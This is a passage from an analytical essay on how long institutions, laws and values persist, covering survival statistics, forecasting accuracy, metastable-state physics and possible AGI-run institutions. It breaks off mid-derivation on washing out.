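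The comparison is limited because only votes from the early twentieth century are old enough to show what happens after 100 years. Widely popular proposals are more likely to pass eventually, so winning any one vote on them matters somewhat less. A state may also reach the same end through another law, which the comparison could miss. The samples of laws from the US Congress and of referendums abroad are smaller and cover shorter periods, but show a similar pattern. All of these policies had a working legal system to keep them in force, so the figures measure how long a law's effect lasts if the state survives. Historically, many states have ended within a century.

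### When the name stays and the content changes

In 1864 Pope Pius IX published a list of modern errors, including the belief that everyone is free to follow whichever religion they think true. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that people have a right to religious freedom. It added that this left untouched the traditional teaching on people's duty towards the true religion, and Catholics still argue about whether the doctrine changed or developed. The Church kept its name, its creed and its line of popes throughout. A Catholic of 1864 who wanted governments to go on privileging the Catholic faith did not get what he wanted, even though the Church survived.

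Amending a constitution usually changes it much less than replacing it does. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutional texts on 92 features. After a year with amendments, the new text had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one, where 1 would mean no change. A replacement had a correlation of 0.53 with its predecessor. If the changes simply accumulate, it takes about 31 such years of amendment to alter a constitution as much as a replacement does. Few constitutions are amended that often, since the records contain only about two amendments per constitution. But a few are changed that much at once. South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution several times through the amendment procedure. Afghanistan, by contrast, made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution.

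The features that help a constitution survive can make its contents less likely to last. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years if it is easy to amend, and 13% if it is hard to amend. Norway's has lasted since 1814, and Ginsburg and Melton attribute this to how easy it is to amend, according to The Local's report on their paper. Making a constitution rigid doesn't reliably preserve its contents either, because the country can replace the whole document. Bolivia's 1828 constitution banned amendments for ten years, but the country had a new one by 1831.

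Suppose someone wants a particular clause to last, such as a ban on torture. The 50-year figures imply an annual replacement risk of about 0.7% for the flexible constitution and 4.1% for the rigid one. The clause is therefore safer in the flexible constitution as long as flexibility adds less than about 3.4 percentage points to the annual risk that an amendment removes it. That threshold is too high if drafters of a new constitution usually copy the clause into it, as they may well do with a popular one. The police could also ignore the clause even if it stayed in the text for centuries.

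For someone who wants their values to last, what matters is whether people in the future still act on them, and an unchanged name or text doesn't guarantee that. Values can also outlive the institution that first promoted them, as Confucian learning outlived the emperors. A person deciding whether to found an institution today also needs to ask whether people would have come to hold those values anyway, a question that close votes help to answer.

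## How far historical rates can be extended

Written records go back about 5,000 years, and some claims about institutions run by AI concern the next million years. Anyone who extends a yearly rate from one period to the other assumes that the record is long enough to estimate the rate, and that the same rate will still apply.

### What an unbroken record can show

Suppose an institution has lasted N years without a break and its yearly hazard, h, is constant. Its chance of lasting that long was exp(−hN). The higher the hazard, the luckier the institution must have been. To find the hazard at which it needed one-in-twenty luck, set the chance to 5%:

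exp(−hN) = 0.05, so h = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If an event has never occurred, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its hazard is no higher than three divided by the length of the record, because a higher hazard would produce an unbroken record less than 5% of the time. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. If 300 patients took a drug and none had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore warns against concluding from zero cases that a drug is harmless.

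For an institution that has lasted 2,000 years, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the annual hazard. At that hazard, its expected remaining life would be 667 years, and it would have a 22% chance of lasting another 1,000. But the same record is compatible with a hazard of one in a billion a year, since the rule gives no lower limit.

The 95% confidence level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works at any level. At 99%, the limit for the same institution is 0.23% a year, or an expected life of about 430 years. At 50%, it is 0.035% a year, or about 2,900 years, still far short of a million.

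A 90% chance of lasting a million years requires a hazard below about one in ten million a year. Showing with 95% confidence that the hazard is that low would require an unbroken record of 28 million years, more than ninety times as long as our species has existed. At any horizon, the same chance of survival and level of confidence require a record about 28 times as long as the horizon.

| Time horizon | Unbroken record needed to show a 90% chance of survival | Record needed to show a 50% chance |
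|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 280 years | 43 years |
| 100 years | 2,800 years | 430 years |
| 1,000 years | 28,000 years | 4,300 years |
| 1 million years | 28 million years | 4.3 million years |

Even the Catholic Church, at a little under 2,000 years old, hasn't existed long enough for this method to show that it has a 90% chance of lasting another century.

Researchers can lengthen the record by pooling institutions. In principle, 28,000 institutions that each lasted 1,000 years would provide 28 million years of observation. But this only works if the institutions fail independently, and England's monasteries did not, since Henry VIII closed them all within a few years. Pooling also measures the failure rate only at the ages observed. In rich countries, about 1 in 10,000 ten-year-olds dies each year. Someone could measure that rate quite accurately by following a million ten-year-olds for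 a year, but if they assumed it stayed constant for life, they would wrongly conclude that people live 10,000 years on average.

A 95% confidence limit also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the hazard is below it. That probability depends on which hazards seemed plausible before anyone looked at the record. Someone who starts by treating all hazards as equally likely should give an institution that has lasted N years a chance of N/(N + T) of lasting another T. For the 2,000-year-old institution, that is 50% for another 2,000 years and 0.2% for another million. The million-year figure comes mostly from the starting assumption, which nearly rules out stability for that long in advance because only 1/100,000 of the range between 0 and 1% lies below one in ten million.

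### The bias from studying survivors

The rule of three works if someone picks the institution before knowing whether it will last, but people usually pick 2,000-year-old institutions because they have lasted. Suppose 10,000 institutions began 2,000 years ago, each with the 220-year expected life of Arbesman's empires. About one would still exist. Someone who found it and applied the rule would conclude that its hazard was at most 0.15% a year, when it was actually 0.45%.

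This mistake is called survivorship bias. Counting the institutions that ended would correct it here, since nearly 10,000 endings over about 2.2 million institution-years give the right rate. Real institutions differ from one another, so an old one may well be safer than average, but its age alone is not enough to tell whether it was safe or lucky.

Nobody can correct the record of human survival in this way. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so the rule of three puts the yearly hazard of extinction from natural causes at no more than about 1 in 100,000. But anyone who does this calculation will find an unbroken record, whatever the hazard was, because if humans had died out, nobody would be around to do it.

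The record is also much shorter for dangers that people have created recently. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years. At 95% confidence, this rules out only hazards above about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of a century without nuclear war would be 2.5%.

### Whether past states are the right comparison

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of comparable cases, so it depends on which cases count as comparable. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It arises in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scores old forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The forecasters had considered 21 plausible candidates in 1988 and 21 in 1997, and in five of those 42 cases the country did so within 25 years, a base rate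 of 12%. If they had considered all 200 or so countries each time, the base rate would have been about 1%.

No society has been run by AGI, so any historical comparison is loose. Such a society would have a 0.1% chance of lasting a century if it survived at the same rate as Chinese emperors' reigns, 0.3% at the rate of listed companies, and 63% at the rate of the empires Arbesman studied.

One argument for still using the historical record as a base rate is that it already covers a great deal of change. The empires Ciliberti studied, drawn from five thousand years of history, lasted only about a third longer on average than Arbesman's ancient ones. Writing, gunpowder and the printing press did not make empires last for tens of thousands of years. The rate also includes causes of collapse that nobody foresaw, whereas a list of the dangers that AI would remove can contain only known ones. Expertise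 is also often a poor substitute for a base rate. In Tetlock's earlier project on expert political judgement, specialists had trouble beating simple extrapolation when they forecast changes of leader, policy and economic conditions.

Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up over a long period. If AGI removed 99% of an empire's risk, its expected life would rise from 220 years to 22,000, but its chance of lasting a million years would still be practically zero. To give the empire a 90% chance of lasting that long, AGI would have to remove about 99.998% of the risk.

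The case for ignoring historical rates is that they reflect particular causes, so they are no guide to the future if those causes disappear. Smallpox killed people for thousands of years, and by 1900 the records were good enough to estimate its yearly death rate, but it has killed nobody since 1978 because vaccination eradicated it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could similarly remove the main causes of institutional collapse, such as the deaths of leaders. Even without AGI, the old rates may be out of date if Scheffer is right that modern states already behave differently.

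Smallpox also shows the limits of this argument, because people still die of other infectious diseases, including AIDS and Covid-19, which nobody knew about in 1900. An AI-run government might likewise fail in ways that no human government could, perhaps because of a software fault shared by every copy of its AI. If the historical record is irrelevant, it provides no evidence that such a government would last even ten years.

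People who are unsure can give some weight to both readings. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this by defining stability in terms of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows how often a given kind of institution lasts. We can then say, for example, that there is a 50% chance this observer would call an institution very stable. In the table below, an AI-run institution is assumed to have either the hazard of Arbesman's empires or a hazard of one in ten million.

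| Probability that the hazard is one in ten million | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 1% | practically zero |
| 1% | 64% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 11% | 9% |
| 50% | 82% | 51% | 45% |

The historical rate matters a good deal over a century but has almost no effect over a million years. Over that longer period, the chance of survival is about nine tenths of the probability someone assigns to the low hazard. Two people who agree about all of history can therefore give very different estimates of survival over a million years.

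### Calendar years or events

A yearly hazard measures danger per unit of time, but states fall in wars, revolutions and succession disputes, whose frequency can change. If these events happened ten times as often and each was as dangerous as before, an empire's mean life would fall from 220 years to 22. Its chance of lasting a century would fall from 63% to 1%, and the period over which it had a 90% chance of survival would fall from 23 years to a little over two.

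*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, the paper argues, while AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year. This estimate combines two trends: the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, total research effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

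MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925–2025 compressed into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They point out that if everything sped up equally, the same things would happen, only sooner. Empires would then survive as many crises as before but last only a tenth as long.

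But people cannot think ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the past century at its normal speed, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Leaders would make more mistakes, so each crisis would be more dangerous and the mean life could be shorter than 22 years. Good advice from AI might instead lengthen it.

Other dangers are equally likely each year however fast technology changes. For example, rulers age at the same speed, and volcanoes erupt no more often. If half of an empire's hazard came from dangers of this kind and the other half rose tenfold, its mean life would be 40 years.

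The empire's chance of survival also depends on how long the faster pace lasts. If the whole hazard rises tenfold for ten years and then returns to normal, the empire has a 42% chance of lasting a century, compared with 1% if the faster pace continues throughout. A claim that AI will speed up history therefore needs to specify how long the faster pace will last.

Researchers have so far measured a much smaller and narrower speed-up. Staff of the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR's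 best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

The estimate rests largely on benchmark scores. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Outsiders cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

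If the pace of dangerous events also doubled, an empire's mean life would fall to 110 years and its chance of lasting a century to 40%. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks with clearly right or wrong answers, and AI is weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

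Several slower steps also have to happen before better models can change how long a government lasts. Companies and officials have to adopt the models, legislatures have to respond, and people have to change what they believe or whom they obey. A president elected for four years still serves four years if research doubles in speed. Some of these steps may speed up as well, and a new weapon could threaten a state long before its institutions adapt. METR's figure is therefore not enough to determine how much to adjust the historical rate at which empires end.

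### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

People who distrust historical rates might ask experts instead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts over ten years or more had been, and found it hard to learn much. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. Forecasters in 1964, for example, predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Researchers seldom had a simple method to compare the forecasts with, so even a correct forecast might have been easy to make.

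The 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues avoids most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes, including successful secessions. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than other forecasters, and over 10 and 25 years they easily beat forecasts based only on the base rate. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters.

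Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, later measured how well the forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation, the specialists' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and the other forecasters' score from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that this difference arises because proliferation has more regular causes. A country needs certain technical means and political motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. If he is right, forecasts about AI-run institutions would hold up well only if such institutions failed in a few regular ways. We don't know whether they would, because nobody has yet seen one fail.

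These results probably make long-range forecasting look better than it is. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately asked about things that change slowly, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period was calm. The specialists gave Iran, on average, a 52% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, so a slightly different history could have changed the scores.

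The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years should, if the risk stays constant, give it a 36% chance within ten years and 67% within 25. Most of those who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk would imply. Someone who makes the same mistake about a regime will overestimate its chance of surviving for a long period.

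In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The yearly hazards below are the constant rates that would produce the average forecasts.

| Time horizon | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% (0.5% a year) | 13% (1.4% a year) |
| 25 years | 11% (0.5% a year) | 18% (0.8% a year) |
| 50 years | 29% (0.7% a year) | 30% (0.7% a year) |
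| 100 years | 40% (0.5% a year) | 42% (0.5% a year) |

The specialists were more accurate over the first 25 years, when nobody used a nuclear weapon. The two groups' 100-year forecasts are almost the same, so this result does not help anyone choose between them over a century. Nobody can score those forecasts until 2097 unless someone uses a nuclear weapon first.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney says he knows of no data set that could be used to judge the accuracy of forecasts over more than a century. He argues that if accuracy declines over years and decades, it probably declines much further over centuries and millennia. But the decline may be slower than people think. Muehlhauser points out that experts' accuracy in Tetlock's earlier work had only moved towards chance after five years, and by less than he had expected, although the work is often cited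 as showing that experts do no better than chance by then.

Some forecasts get easier as the horizon lengthens. A regime with a constant 1% chance of ending each year has about a 50% chance of lasting 69 years, but it will almost certainly be gone in 1,000. That forecast depends on knowing the yearly chance, and it does not help predict what will replace the regime.

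## Metastable states, which hold for a long time and then give way

A metastable state holds a system for a long time compared with the system's everyday fluctuations, but the system eventually leaves it. For example, a ball might sit in the shallower of two valleys while the ground shakes at random. Most shakes push the ball a little way up the slope, and it rolls back. Rarely, several pushes in the same direction carry it over the ridge into the deeper valley. Physicists developed this picture for particles and molecules, and ecologists use it for lakes and forests. People also apply it to political regimes, which is harder to justify.

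### The time to settle and the time to leave

The ball's settling time is how long it takes for its position to stop depending on where in the valley it started. Its mean stay is the average time before it crosses the ridge. Suppose the settling time is a week and the mean stay is 100 years. Over a day, the ball's position depends mostly on the latest push. It will almost certainly remain in the shallower valley for a year. Like the regime with a 1% yearly hazard, it has a 90% chance of still being there after about ten years, but practically no chance after 1,000.

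The claim "the ball is stable" is therefore fair by the 90% standard for horizons between about a week and ten years. In *Poisson-noise induced escape from a metastable state* (2010), probability leaves the valley at a steady rate only over a similar range of times, those much longer than the settling time and much shorter than the mean stay. If a system takes about as long to settle as it does to leave, no such range exists and the system is not metastable.

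Over tens of thousands of years, the ball crosses the ridge many times in both directions, and the valley it started in no longer affects where it is likely to be. If the two valleys have the same shape but one is deeper by three times the strength of the noise, the ball spends about 20 times as long in the deeper one. Someone can therefore predict with 95% confidence which valley the ball will be in a year from now or 100,000 years from now, but not 100 years from now.

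### How long the ball stays

In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers estimated how fast particles escape from a valley when the noise is weak, as Soskin and Linnik (2022) recount in *Short-time scales in the Kramers problem*. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, gives the formula for a ball with so much friction that it has no momentum, as if it were rolling through honey:

mean stay ≈ 2π / √(V″(x)·|V″(z)|) × exp[(V(z) − V(x)) / ε]

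V is the height of the surface, x is the bottom of the valley and z is the top of the ridge. V(z) − V(x) is the height of the barrier, and dividing it by the noise strength, ε, gives the barrier in noise units. V″ measures how sharply the surface curves. A flatter valley floor or ridge top lengthens the stay only modestly; for example, the stay doubles if the floor curves a quarter as sharply.

The barrier's height matters far more because it is in the exponent. Raising it from 5 noise units to 10 multiplies the mean stay by e⁵, or about 148. In the table, the factor before the exponential is one year.

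| Barrier in noise units | Mean stay | Horizon with a 90% chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 years | 16 years |
| 10 | 22,000 years | 2,300 years |
| 15 | 3.3 million years | 340,000 years |
| 20 | 490 million years | 51 million years |

Berglund's sketch of a proof explains the exponential by dividing time into equal intervals and treating each as an attempt to leave the valley. An attempt succeeds only if the noise pushes the ball all the way up, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the height of the climb. The ball settles again between attempts, so earlier failures don't affect the next one and the hazard is constant. Arbesman and Ciliberti found the same pattern for empires. Their results are consistent with a fixed valley, but also with any other process that has a constant hazard.

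A small error in the estimated barrier produces a large error in the estimated mean stay. Suppose someone estimates a barrier at 10 noise units, give or take 2. The mean stay could be anywhere from 3,000 to 163,000 years. This hardly matters for a horizon of 100 years, since the chance of staying that long is at least 97%. For a horizon of 10,000 years, the chance could be anywhere from 3% to 94%.

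Because mean lifetime grows exponentially with the barrier, lasting a million years can sound less demanding when stated as a barrier height. If the factor in front of the exponential is one year, empires with a mean life of 220 years have a barrier of 5.4 noise units, and a 90% chance of lasting a million years requires a barrier of about 16. Tripling an empire's barrier may sound easier than removing 99.998% of its risk, but it is no more likely, because they are the same change. Nobody has measured how much AGI would raise the barrier of any institution.

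A state's expected life depends as much on the noise as on the barrier. Shocks about 40% larger double ε, which grows with the square of their size, so a barrier of 10 noise units becomes a barrier of 5. Doubling the frequency of shocks also doubles ε if small shocks add up before the state has recovered, and this can cut the expected life by a factor of 148. If each war or revolution is dangerous only by itself, doubling their frequency just halves the expected life. The effect of a faster pace of history on a regime's life therefore depends on whether recovery speeds up too.

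Kramers assumed a stream of small, independent pushes. *Escape driven by α-stable white noises* considers noise that includes sudden jumps. A large enough jump carries the ball past the ridge without it having to climb, so a high barrier gives less protection. Invasions and pandemics look more like jumps than small pushes, which is one reason to distrust very long lifetimes calculated from the formula.

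### Long transients, which look stable without a valley

A ball that seems to be at rest may be creeping down a slope that used to be a valley. In *Transient phenomena in ecology*, Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2018) imagine a surface that slowly changes shape. A valley gets shallower until its floor and the neighbouring ridge merge and disappear, leaving only a slope. If the slope is nearly flat, the ball moves so slowly that it seems still for a long time. Hastings and colleagues call the vanished valley a ghost. Ghosts are one cause of long transients, which are patterns that seem stable for a long time and then give way in much less time than they lasted.

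Hastings and colleagues give the example of about 70 shallow lakes in the Netherlands. When the water level fell, plants spread across the lake beds and the water became clear. After the water rose again, some lakes turned murky at once. Others stayed clear for more than four years, although they say the clear state was no longer stable. Anyone who tested one of these clear lakes in the third year could have concluded that it had recovered permanently.

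It is hard to be sure that the valley had gone, because a storm may have knocked some of the lakes out of a shallow one. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* warns that calling a state transient usually means only that nobody has yet found a stable state that explains it. The opposite mistake is also possible. In the model in *Characterizing long transients in consumer-resource systems with group defense and nonreproductive stages* (2022), two states that look like alternative stable states are both long transients.

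In a mathematical model, we can know for certain whether the valley exists. *Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of ocean plankton and the oxygen they produce. When oxygen production is set just below the level at which the healthy state disappears, the oxygen concentration falls quickly at first, then stays within 10% of its healthy value from about time 30 to time 300 before collapsing to zero. The model contains no noise, so the collapse was certain from the start. An observer who applied the rule of three to those 270 time units without a collapse would have put the hazard at no more than about 1% per unit of time. The rule fails because it assumes a constant hazard, whereas the hazard near a ghost is practically zero for a long time and then very high.

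The quiet period also lasts longest when the system has only just passed the point of no return. In one common case, its length is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance past that point, so a system 100 times closer to it takes ten times as long to collapse. A long quiet period could therefore mean either that the valley is deep or that it has only just vanished.

Long transients can also occur near an unstable balance point, such as the top of a mountain pass. A ball that rolls down from a peak towards the pass slows as it approaches, lingers, and then rolls down one side. Hastings and colleagues call this a crawl-by. The ball's distance from the balance point grows by a fixed percentage each period, so it stays tiny for most of that time. If the distance starts at one ten-thousandth of what anyone would notice and grows by 1% a year, it takes about 900 years to become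 noticeable. Value drift in an institution could follow the same course if each small departure from the founders' goals made the next one slightly larger.

Laboratory populations of flour beetles seem to behave this way. In many experiments, the number of beetles stayed roughly constant for a long time before it began to fluctuate. Morozov and colleagues think these populations started close to an unstable equilibrium, because a model that predicts beetle numbers well has one. Other populations that started with similar numbers never had the quiet period, so a small initial difference determined whether a population looked stable.

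Successive calm periods can even get longer without any of them being stable. This can happen when three species compete like rock, paper and scissors, so that each can displace one of the others. In the simplest models, each species in turn dominates for longer than the one before. An observer who saw successive species dominate for 100, 200 and 400 years might conclude that the system was becoming more stable, although the next species always takes over. Random noise eventually stops these periods from lengthening.

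### Systems with fast and slow parts

In 1961 Herbert Simon and Albert Ando described another way a state can be stable only for a while. They studied nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. Simon illustrated this with a building that has good insulation between its rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles inside each room.

Suppose that temperature differences within a room halve every ten minutes and differences between rooms halve every ten hours. One room starts at an average of 10 degrees and the other at 20. After an hour, the temperature within each room is almost uniform, but the two rooms still differ by more than 9 degrees. After three days, both are at about 15 degrees. The rooms reached a short-run equilibrium within the hour and then lost it, without any outside disturbance or any barrier to cross.

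Simon and Ando showed that over short periods each group behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, the details inside each group stop mattering, and the groups affect one another only through their averages. Someone who studies one room for an hour can therefore predict its temperature for the next hour very well without knowing where it will end up.

An observer who sees only the short run can even pick the wrong winner. Morozov and colleagues describe a model of two competing species, one of which changes 500 times as fast as the other. The faster species seems to be dying out for about the first 20 units of time, but in the end it is the only one left.

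Some parts of a society also change faster than others. A party system may settle within a few elections, while the population's religion or language changes over centuries. People who claim that the party system is stable usually treat religion and language as fixed, which is reasonable over 20 years but not over 500.

### When the landscape changes

Slow changes can raise or lower the barrier. Suppose a regime's barrier starts at 10 noise units and sinks steadily to 5 over 1,000 years, again with a prefactor of one year. The regime has a 99.4% chance of surviving the first century. If someone measured the hazard perfectly during that century and assumed it would stay the same, they would give the regime a 94% chance of lasting the millennium. Its actual chance is 26%, and if it reaches the last century, it has a 59% chance of surviving to the end.

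If the barrier sinks steadily, the hazard grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in ageing people. The same pattern could describe the ageing states that Scheffer and colleagues studied. In the earlier made-up example of such a state, the barrier would sink by just under two noise units over the first two centuries and then stop.

The clearest evidence that a social landscape can move comes from the words people use. In *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026) studied how often 364 English words, half associated with reasoning and half with emotion, appeared in books between 1850 and 2019. The reasoning words became more common and the emotional words rarer until about 1980, then both trends reversed. The researchers estimated a separate landscape for each date and found that the landscape itself had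 changed around 1980 too. A landscape fitted only to the years before 1980 would have predicted the wrong direction for the years after.

### Warning signs and why they fail

The ball's motion sometimes gives warning that the valley is becoming shallower. As the floor flattens, the ball rolls back more slowly after each push and wanders further from the bottom. If the floor's curvature falls to a quarter, the ball takes four times as long to return and its typical distance from the bottom doubles. Its positions in successive years also become more strongly correlated. If the return time rises from one year to four, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Ecologists look for these changes, and the slow recovery of Europe's first farmers and the Pueblo societies before they collapsed may be an example of the same slowing.

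The warning depends on the floor of the valley, but how long the ball is likely to stay there depends mostly on the height of the ridge. If the ridge sinks but the floor stays the same, the ball behaves as before until it escapes, so there is no warning. There is also no warning if the valley never changes and an unlucky series of pushes drives the ball out. For a long transient, the warning may come too late, since the system may have passed the point of no return long before anyone began to measure it. *Mechanisms causing the transition between spatial pattern long transients* (Xu and DeAngelis, 2025) simulates regular patterns of species that hold for a long time and then switch after minor chance events, although the environment has not changed.

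Hastings and colleagues say that existing methods can miss an approaching shift or raise a false alarm, and that false alarms can be very costly. Ecological records are usually short and noisy, and records of political states are no better. If a political state takes 20 years to recover from a shock, a century of data contains only about five recoveries, too few to show whether recovery is slowing.

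The choice of what to measure matters too. Morozov and colleagues report that during the quiet period in the flour beetle experiments, the number of adults was already fluctuating while the numbers of larvae and pupae stayed constant. Researchers who counted only larvae would have missed this sign of the coming change. A political scientist who watched only election results might likewise miss a change in the army's loyalty.

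Some researchers have tried to predict when a transient will end. *A model free method of predicting transient dynamics in anaerobic digestion* describes an approach that needs either historical data or a complete record of a control run. An engineer can run a second tank of microbes as the control, but there is no historical record of a society run by AGI and no way to run a second copy of a country for comparison.

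### Fitting a landscape to societies

Bae and colleagues also tried to estimate the forces acting on real countries. They used yearly data from 1992 to 2022 on the level of democracy, economic inequality and income per person in 148 countries. From the yearly changes they estimated the drift, which is the average direction in which countries with given values move, and the noise, which is how much their movements vary around that average. In the ball picture, drift corresponds to the slope and noise to the shaking.

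Poor and middle-income countries tended to drift towards a single region of moderate democracy and fairly high inequality. Rich countries tended to drift towards either high or low democracy and away from the middle, where the noise was also stronger. This looks like two stable regions separated by an unstable one. Bae and colleagues point to separate evidence that half-democratic regimes are less durable than either democracies or autocracies.

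The fit does not show how long a rich democracy would last, because that depends on the height of the ridge, and a ball seldom visits a high ridge. If the ridge is 10 noise units high, the ball spends about 22,000 times as long near the valley floor as on an equally wide strip at the top. Bae and colleagues had 4,570 yearly observations, so with a ridge that high, they would probably have had none from the top, where data matter most for estimating the lifetime. If they had many observations from the top, the ridge would have to be low.

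Their simulations suggest that the valleys may not be very deep. They started 1,000 simulated histories from the position of the United States in 1992, and by 2022 these had spread over a wide range of democracy and inequality. If the country had started near the floor of a deep valley, the histories would have stayed close to it for those 30 years. But an imprecise estimate of the drift or noise could also scatter the histories, so the spread is weak evidence that American democracy is fragile.

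Bae and colleagues used data from 1992 onward because they wanted a fairly uniform period. That starting point excludes the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, when a group of regimes crossed the ridge within about two years. They also assumed that the landscape for countries stayed fixed, so unlike the landscape for words, it could not show change over time.

The shocks also do not look much like a stream of small, independent pushes. Around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, countries made moves that are improbable under the fitted model. Many countries made them at the same time, so the 148 countries provide less evidence than 148 independent cases would. Applying Kramers' formula to this model would probably give lifetimes that are too long.

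With more than one variable, drift can go round in circles, and no surface slopes downhill all the way round a circle, so such cases have no ordinary landscape. Berglund describes a more general method that replaces the height of the ridge with the most likely route out. Bae and colleagues drew a landscape for words, whose frequency is a single number, and maps of arrows for countries. They describe their results as regularities across a group of cases, because each country has only one history and the model treats countries with the same three values as interchangeable.

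For the more distant past, they used data on 25 regions from the Seshat database, at 100-year intervals from 3800 BC to AD 1800. The drift ran from small societies with little administration towards large ones with writing, money and officials. This pattern looks more like a long slope than a pair of valleys. A small chiefdom on such a slope might seem settled for centuries without being in a metastable state.

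Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, estimated how long that climb took. They combined nine measures of social complexity into one score for each region and century. They lined up the regions by the date each first crossed a threshold between low and high complexity, then fitted a single S-shaped curve to all of them. The rise from the lower plateau to the upper one took about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with a looser definition of where the plateaus begin and end.

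The estimate uses 23 of 35 regions, because the other 12, including every region in Oceania and Australia, never crossed the threshold. Those 12 had only about six centuries of data on average, compared with nearly 60 for the others, so they may have had too little time to cross it. Leaving out regions that were slow to rise, or that never would have, makes the climb look faster and more regular than it was.

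Wand and Hoyer also measured how long political institutions and cultures lasted without a major break around the time each region crossed the threshold. Political institutions lasted about 500 years on average and cultures a little over 1,000. In Egypt, the same culture lasted more than 3,000 years by their definition, although central rule broke down several times. No region completed the whole climb under one continuous set of institutions.

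These figures roughly indicate when the background can be treated as fixed. A 220-year empire lasts less than a tenth as long as the 2,500-year climb from low to high complexity, so its surroundings change fairly little in its lifetime. Over 1,000 years, the surrounding society could complete two fifths of that climb, and a hazard estimated at the start would be out of date. The climb takes only five times as long as the 500 years given for institutions, whereas the slow change in the building example took 60 times as long as the fast one. Societies may therefore not separate neatly into fast and slow parts.

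The evidence for the upper plateau is also weaker than it looks, because an S-shaped curve always levels off and the data end before most of the world industrialised. Someone who fitted the same curve to the most complex societies in 1750 might have concluded that those societies had reached their final state. Within two centuries, factories, railways and mass schooling had changed them more than the previous thousand years had.

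## Washing out, or when the starting point stops mattering

A ball that has crossed the ridge many times may be back in the valley where it started, but not because it started there. Similarly, a democracy founded today may still exist in 500 years, yet its founding may make no difference by then because the country would eventually have become a democracy anyway.

Washing out means that such a difference fades, and a claim that this has happened must specify a date, just as a claim of stability must. In a note to his Forethought essay, MacAskill says that an action's effects wash out by time T if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of any time after T.

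### When the state lasts but the difference fades

Suppose a country either is a democracy or is not. Each year a democracy has a chance a of ceasing to be one, and any other country has a chance b of becoming one. Let p be the chance that a country is a democracy now if it started as one, and q the chance if it did not. To be a democracy next year, a country must either be one already and stay one, or not be one and become one:

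next year's p = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

next year's q = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

Subtracting one line from the other gives the difference that the starting point makes:

next year's (p − q) = (p − q)(1 − a − b)

At the start p is 1 and q is 0, so the difference is 1. After t years it is (1 − a − b)^t.

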